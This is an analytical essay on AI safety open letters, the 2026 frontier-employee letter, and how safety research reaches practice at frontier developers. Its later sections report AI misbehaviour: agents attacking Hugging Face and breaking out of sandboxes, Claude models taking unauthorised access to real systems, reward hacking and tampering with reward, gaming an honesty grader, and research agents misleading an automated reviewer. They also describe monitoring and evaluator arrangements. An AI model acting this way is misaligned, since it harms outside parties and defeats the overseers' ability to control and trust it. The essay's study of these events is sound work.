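The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange this quickly. The institute published the letter on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and collected 31,810 signatures. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", so people with quite different worries could sign it.

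No leading developer paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He was more encouraged by what governments had done. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. The letter probably caused little of this, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before anyone signed. Aguirre concluded that lawmakers would have to force companies to be responsible.

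The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. In one sentence, it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, signed too. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

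The Center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. A student who feared looking foolish for raising these risks could now point out that the people who wrote her textbook had signed. But a chief executive could sign this statement without changing any training plans, whereas signing the pause letter meant calling for a halt to his own work. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories accepted the concern, but poor evidence that they acted on it.

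Surveys show no sign that the two statements changed what most researchers believed. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023. The wording changed between the rounds, but a large shift would probably have been visible. Researchers may have become more willing to mention the risk, but the surveys did not measure this.

Results for the public are also hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. Neither survey has a matching result from before the statement, so the figures don't show how many people it persuaded.

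### The superintelligence statement and the International AI Safety Report

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry, Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

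An employee of a frontier developer who signed this statement might be opposing her employer's declared goal, so the statement is better suited to persuading politicians than to uniting staff. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that in November 2026 Representative Greg Casar was promoting a bill, drafted with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligent AI. The bill resembles the statement, but that doesn't show that the statement led to it, since in the meantime AI systems had attacked real companies and many employees had issued their own warnings.

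Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI summit in Britain, and Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who write it. The second edition, published in February 2026, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the available safeguards work. It does not recommend particular policies and, unlike an open letter, does not need signatures.

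The report is written mainly for officials, but an engineer could also use it to find out which safeguards have failed and under what conditions. It can therefore help engineers understand safety work, whereas a one-sentence statement only exposes them to it and perhaps makes them more likely to accept it. The report has already had some influence on research planning, since the first Singapore Consensus drew on it. Counting how often developers cite it when they explain a choice of test or safeguard would help show whether it reaches the people who train models.

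### Employees speak together

The Hill reported in 2024 on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising them over risks.

On 28 July 2026, over 1,100 employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI systems could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development.

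The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and counted 1,134 signatories, 867 of whom gave their names. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

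The letter's signatures are some of the best public evidence about people whom surveys of AI researchers tend to miss. They show that concern has spread well beyond safety teams, at least among leaders. However, they give only a minimum count of the people who are concerned. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked open letters or never seen this one.

Almost a quarter of the July signatories (267) withheld their names, even though signing carried less risk than in 2024. The 2024 group had criticised their employers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the 2026 request. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Some anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers, and others may value their privacy.

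#### What the signatories agreed on

The common position was narrow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down together. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes both Sawyer's and Achiam's doubts.

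In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this breadth to the letter's wording. The organisers asked for preparations and left open whether to slow down now. They wrote "pace" instead of the earlier campaigners' "pause", and they did not spell out the worst dangers. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the request, considers this close to the best possible trade-off between what a letter says and who will sign it.

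The trade-off makes the letter less useful inside a company. Suppose a test produces a worrying result, and an engineer wants to delay training by a month. She can point to hundreds of colleagues who think the industry needs a way to slow down, but she can't claim that they would slow down over this result. Her managers can also reply that the letter called for coordination between companies, not a delay by one of them.

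#### Traceable consequences

The letter's vocabulary has spread. Amodei called his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a US law, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

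That delay does not show that the letter had an effect, because Amodei has worked on AI risk since at least 2016 and the same long-held belief could explain both his signature and the delay. Better evidence would be a case in which a company's leaders had not signed the letter but changed a plan after their staff cited it.

Politicians have also begun to cite employees' warnings in their arguments. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists had to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

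Politicians have been more willing to repeat warnings than to pass laws. President Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. There is even less evidence about customers, mainly Amodei's remark that they sometimes reward a company's responsible practices.

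### Letters and incidents in the same months

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. On the day of the letter, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to slow down, and Gold reports that he connected this to the attack. A change in a company's behaviour that August could therefore have come from the attack, the letter or both.

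A hypothetical example shows why the effect of an open letter is hard to separate from that of a recent incident. Suppose that 30% of a company's engineers would support a slower pace with neither event, 33% after the letter alone, 38% after the incident alone and 45% after both. An outside observer would see only the 45%, and could not tell that the letter would add three points without the incident but seven among people who had just heard about it.

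Organisers have good reason to publish when people are already paying attention, so this overlap is to be expected. The incident may also have led some employees to sign, in which case the number of signatures partly reflects the incident's effect.

A company could separate the two with a small experiment. It would tell a random half of its staff how many of their colleagues had signed, tell the other half something unrelated, and record who raised a safety concern over the next few months. Both groups would know about the incident, so it could not explain a difference between them. Staff would talk to one another, so the measured effect would be smaller than the real one.

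### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of the 2023 statements objected that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people, one in the United States and Britain and two in the United States only (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

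The table compares people who had read about existential risks with people who had read nothing. "Significant" means the difference remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they had registered.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | not reported | +0.25, significant |
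| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | not reported | +0.12 |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harms are (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it and, if anything, slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 points in May fits the objection, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

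These results concern laypeople who answered questions soon after reading a few headlines. Crowding out could still happen in institutions, where time and money are limited. A company with ten testers, for example, has to decide how many will check for bias and how many will check whether a model helps with biological weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

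*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews each premise of the distraction argument and finds it largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms in public debate as a whole has held steady or grown while discussion of extinction has increased. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without the discussion of extinction. Staff numbers and budgets at frontier developers would be a more direct test.

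### Telling people what experts think

Many campaigners try to persuade people by reporting how many experts are worried. In experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, telling laypeople how strongly scientists agree has generally changed their estimates of that agreement more than it has changed their own beliefs about the subject. These results may not apply to AI, because AI researchers agree much less about the danger than climate scientists do about the cause of global warming.

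Summaries of expert opinion can also overstate it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent and severe loss of human power, which people could survive. The median isn't a consensus either, since about half of respondents gave a lower number. Campaigners could accurately say that 72% of respondents in the latest round, from December 2024, wanted more safety research, which is a less dramatic claim but much closer to a shared view.

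This matters more for an audience of AI researchers than for the public, because researchers can look up the survey and may know people who answered it. They may also respond differently from laypeople to news that their peers are worried, because they don't have to rely on experts, have their own views of the technical argument, and may care more about whether colleagues will take them seriously. The climate experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a letter affects a research group.

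### Whether campaigns polarise

If one political party adopts a warning, supporters of the other may reject it along with the research behind it. So far, AI campaigns have attracted people from both sides. Bannon and prominent scientists both signed the 2025 statement. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as the technology arm of the American labour federation AFL-CIO and the Progressive Democrats of America.

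Such lists show that leaders can agree, but they don't show how their followers react. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for political ideology, but their main results are averages over all participants. If warnings had alarmed the left and annoyed the right, the average could have hidden the difference. Their data are public, so another researcher could easily check for one.

Among AI researchers, the sharper division may be over who should control the technology. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and sees "capture and centralized control" of AI as the biggest danger, according to TVW. In the weeks around *Pacing the Frontier*, other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. A researcher who builds open models might see a call to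 control the pace of AI as a rival's attempt to restrict competitors, and might then trust the safety research associated with it less. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this worry by applying his rules only to frontier companies.

### Warnings that recruit builders

Another objection is that warnings advertise the product. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Commercial motives can't explain why academics with nothing to sell signed, or why so many employees signed anonymously in July 2026. Even sincere warnings, though, can draw people and money into AI development.

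Amodei's career shows how taking warnings about AI seriously can be a reason to build frontier AI. He joined the field in 2014 for its benefits to medicine and soon began to worry about its risks. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful developer could reduce the danger from the whole industry. He acknowledges that this strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

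Amodei's argument rests largely on recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would explain how public concern could change a developer whose leaders don't share it. Losing a few sought-after researchers could be enough, even if most applicants are like the students in Abdalla and colleagues' survey, who ranked ethics last among their criteria for a job.

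The claim comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and he does not name the practices or the rivals that copied them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. He still thinks the effects are usually good. His main objection is that a company that races to build superintelligence to set an example also encourages its rivals to race, which is not worth doing if the example is not safe enough.

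Recruiters could test both sides of this argument by asking everyone who receives an offer what they would have done if the company had no reputation for safety. If most would have joined a less careful developer, the reputation is probably doing some good by drawing talent away from such developers. If many would have stayed out of frontier AI, it is helping to speed up development that the signatories want to be able to slow.

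## How safety research enters practice inside frontier developers

Recruits who care about safety change a developer only if their knowledge affects its models. A safety finding affects a model when someone uses it to change the model's training data, rewards, tests or release plan, and a different team usually controls each of these. The table lists seven ways a finding can reach those teams.

| Route | How a finding travels | Where it can stop |
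|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A researcher brings a method with her | She joins a team that doesn't train the main models |
| In-house safety team | The team tries a fix on the company's own models | The training team has no time to adopt it |
| Joint paper | Outsiders work with staff who can use unreleased models | The project ends at publication |
| Outside evaluator | Testers report flaws to the company | The company limits what they see, or ignores them |
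| Grant | The company pays outsiders to study a problem | Nobody inside needs the answer |
| Internal training | Engineers learn about known hazards | The course doesn't cover their own task |
| Safety framework | A written rule attaches a duty to a test result | The test misses the danger |

One project can use several routes at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of AI models. Chen was on Anthropic's fellowship programme, Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Kirchner worked at Anthropic. Together they could test their approach on a partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders could not have done alone.

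Internal training is the route with the least public evidence. No frontier developer appears to have published what a new engineer must learn about safety research before working on a training run. Anthropic does publish a safety roadmap, partly because many of the roadmap's goals need people in different departments to coordinate. Some of those people presumably learn about safety research through that coordination.

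### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback has probably spread further than any other technique from safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing people two short clips and asking which was better. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised until the program gave it a high score. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, so the method offered a way to train systems when an objective is hard to specify completely.

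In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Other developers soon collected large amounts of feedback too. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 2023 chatbot, drew on over 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen and colleagues.

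Commercial value probably explains most of this speed. A raw language model continues a text instead of answering a question, so training it to follow instructions made it worth paying for. The method's inventors also worked at companies that could afford to try it on large models. Neither advantage depended on persuading colleagues that AI could be dangerous. A method that only makes a rare disaster less likely lacks this commercial appeal, so it may spread much more slowly.

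### Reward hacking at Anthropic

Reward hacking was one of the five problems on the 2016 list that Amodei helped write. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the problem later changed the way his company trains models. That training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. If an environment rewards a shortcut, the model learns to look for shortcuts.

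1. While training Claude Sonnet 3.7, staff noticed only late on that the model tended to cheat. They began building tools to catch bad habits earlier.
2. In February 2026, staff noticed that a newer model, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and piling on caveats to score well for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments.
3. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.
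4. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

In this case, the people who train the models interrupted their work over a safety concern months before Anthropic knew of any serious incident. They could see the problem in their own training runs, which probably made it easier to accept than a hypothetical one. Cheating also makes the product worse, since customers have no use for code that only appears to work.

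Anthropic later tested what happens without such checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments that had rewarded cheating or could have, then ran it in simulations based partly on the summer 2026 incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not go as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating leads to worse behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much the April clean-up helped, because all 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas Anthropic had found problems of any kind in only a little over a tenth of its normal mix of environments.

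### Warnings already in print

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both have established safety teams, so ignorance of AI safety can't explain what happened.

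Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two failings in the models. The models may have explained away signs that the systems they had reached were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both failings in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Yet in these tests it had relied largely on a single layer of protection and usually checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

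A letter from Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later, on 23 July, and that review found Anthropic's incidents.

More awareness would have helped with some of the problems that Anthropic has described, but not all of them.

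| What went wrong | Would better-informed staff have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Tests at outside organisations had too little protection | Perhaps, if the people arranging them had applied the warnings in the system cards |
| New environments outpaced the checks | Probably not, because the checkers could not keep up |
| Reviewers dismissed some correct alarms as false | Probably |
| Audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe | No, because the audits themselves were inadequate |

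Anthropic acknowledged the last of these problems after examining the incidents more closely, and has since added tests for these behaviours. OpenAI had a similar experience. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

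Casper and colleagues argued in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Anthropic's remedies support this argument because none of them required a new discovery. The company now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that the test environment is sealed before every test, and monitor the model live. OpenAI's case fits the argument less well because its agents escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

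### How much outside advice developers take

Developers rarely say which recommendations they have followed, but a count is available for OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Few outsiders could have run such large experiments, so the company asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, made 17 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it also gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

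The count gives a minor clarification the same weight as a new experiment, and it covers only advice that OpenAI had asked for. It is still better evidence than a list of partners, because it describes how the company changed what it did. If developers listed the advice they accepted and rejected in every review, outsiders could see which kinds they tend to reject.

System cards are less informative about uptake. OpenAI says it supplemented its own tests of GPT-5 with outside ones, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The people who assess models evidently know and use this work, but those who choose the training data may never have seen it.

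Advice about a company's reasoning seems harder to act on than a report of a specific flaw. In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would automate AI research dangerously. METR (2026) reviewed it and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took changes into account and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For instance, a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence because its sample was small and its questions were coarse.

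When research identifies a specific flaw, the developer has an obvious remedy. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI's work with government testers has led to stronger safeguards. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified this.

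Developers can also learn from each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic. Both companies said their newer models, released after the tests, were better, but those models could have improved for other reasons.

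All developers can read the same published research, yet their safety practices differ widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic earned the highest grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades partly depend on openness, so they may understate what a secretive company does. Even so, the wide spread suggests that access to research is not the main constraint on safety practice.

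### What the companies changed after the incidents

The strongest responses came after agents had caused trouble outside the laboratory. These responses also show how a safety framework can turn a test result into an instruction for people who have never read the research behind it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and on 7 August OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It therefore extended live monitoring to all Astra use that involved tools.

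Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new procedure in which automated monitors inspect what a model does and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false; otherwise, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the use it covers.

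Both companies also paused some of their work.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, by August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |

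The pauses were long enough to repair environments, but OpenAI's first round of repairs did not prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which led to the second pause. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and escaped, but that it saw no easy way for them to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

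Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. Claude's unauthorized actions seem to have changed the company's practice within weeks, whereas years of papers on the same hazards had not led to a pause. The papers still mattered, because staff needed the existing research to know what to fix.

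Anthropic took its best-known measure before the incidents were public, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) confirms that the move began in April. Anthropic says it did this because its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

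Some Anthropic researchers also temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. This could spread safety knowledge better than a lecture, because people who have repaired a safeguard may remember it when they next design a training run. Anthropic has not reported whether this happened, but it could check by comparing how often the returning researchers and the colleagues who stayed flag problems in new environments.

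### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could follow a model's development instead of testing it shortly before release. Both companies have started hosting evaluators, but on quite different terms. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic, and on NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the agreements, for OpenAI.

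| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, without internal chat |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside each agreed scope |
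| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risks | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's six staff at Anthropic may publicly dispute a redaction but may not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is on the lowest of three tiers, where an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs permission to publish.

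OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's project lasts four months and Transluce's first one six weeks. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

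These restrictions matter because employees often know which questions to ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that her team has stopped checking a certain alarm. An assessor who sees only approved documents would probably never learn this.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, while two of them believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders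 can't tell which account is right, but either one gives colleagues reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

Evaluators can bring knowledge into a company as well as take it out. Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This is one of the most direct ways for outside interpretability research to reach a training run. But the arrangement is closer to consultancy than to inspection, and a consultant has less reason than an inspector to publish results that embarrass the company.

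Payment creates a similar conflict of interest. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nobody has yet shown that either arrangement changed a training decision. A useful first report would list what the evaluators recommended and what the company did in response, as METR did for gpt-oss.

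### When AI systems do the research

All these routes assume that people build the systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. The figure is for August and comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is at best a rough guide. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, though the company did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its research.

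Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do part of the safety work too. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train each one out of a small model.

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey, proposed a method and described it in a short paper.
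3. An automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and tried again.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

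A model that rose from 40% to 70% would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not succeed by improving on one easy test alone.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

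The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check for lost ability and scored above zero, and a researcher able to run experiments might have noticed and fixed the fault. Still, five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost $960, excluding the computing power for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

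In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for the half-trained version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a test of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The trial comes closer to real practice than the work on small models, but it covers only the problems the researchers chose to measure.

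#### What is left for people to know

Agents like these change the first stage of awareness, because a developer can instruct an agent to search for relevant papers that an engineer might never come across. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Almost all (98%) of their methods for sycophancy built on one published approach. Agents may therefore quickly use safety research that has clear methods and good benchmarks, while less popular ideas could go on being ignored.

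People still have to decide what the agents should fix. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. An agent told to raise a set of benchmark scores has no reason to look for dangers those benchmarks don't measure, so the people who choose them need broad knowledge of safety research. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point, however, did not improve their results.

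People also have to judge the answers. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agents reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Honest agents could also mislead developers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, and a developer would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Benchmarks give some protection, which is why Chen and colleagues limited their study to problems that have them.

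If Bowkis and colleagues are right, automation means that fewer people need to know the safety literature, but those who do must meet a higher standard. A company may need only a few people to approve the agents' work, and each mistake they make could affect every model trained afterwards. Anthropic's human reviewers have already dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments. A company could test its reviewers by inserting known errors into the work they review and recording how many they catch.

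## Laws, codes and audits that require developers to follow safety research

Frontier developers have so far largely decided for themselves how much safety research their staff must know. A law can make part of that decision for them, and it can influence people whom no argument has persuaded. If a company has to publish how it tests for AI systems evading human control, the engineer who writes the description has to find out which tests exist, choose some and defend the choice, even if she thinks the danger isn't real.

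| Duty | What it forces staff to do | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Use the state of the art | Read current research and justify their choice of method | EU Code of Practice |
| Publish a safety framework | Write down tests, thresholds and safeguards, then follow them | EU code, California, New York, Illinois |
| Train staff | Learn about AI in general | EU AI Act |
| Protect people who report hazards | Tell colleagues their rights and answer their reports | EU code, California, Illinois |
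| Undergo an audit | Show an outside expert evidence of compliance | Illinois, from 2028 |

### The EU's AI-literacy duty

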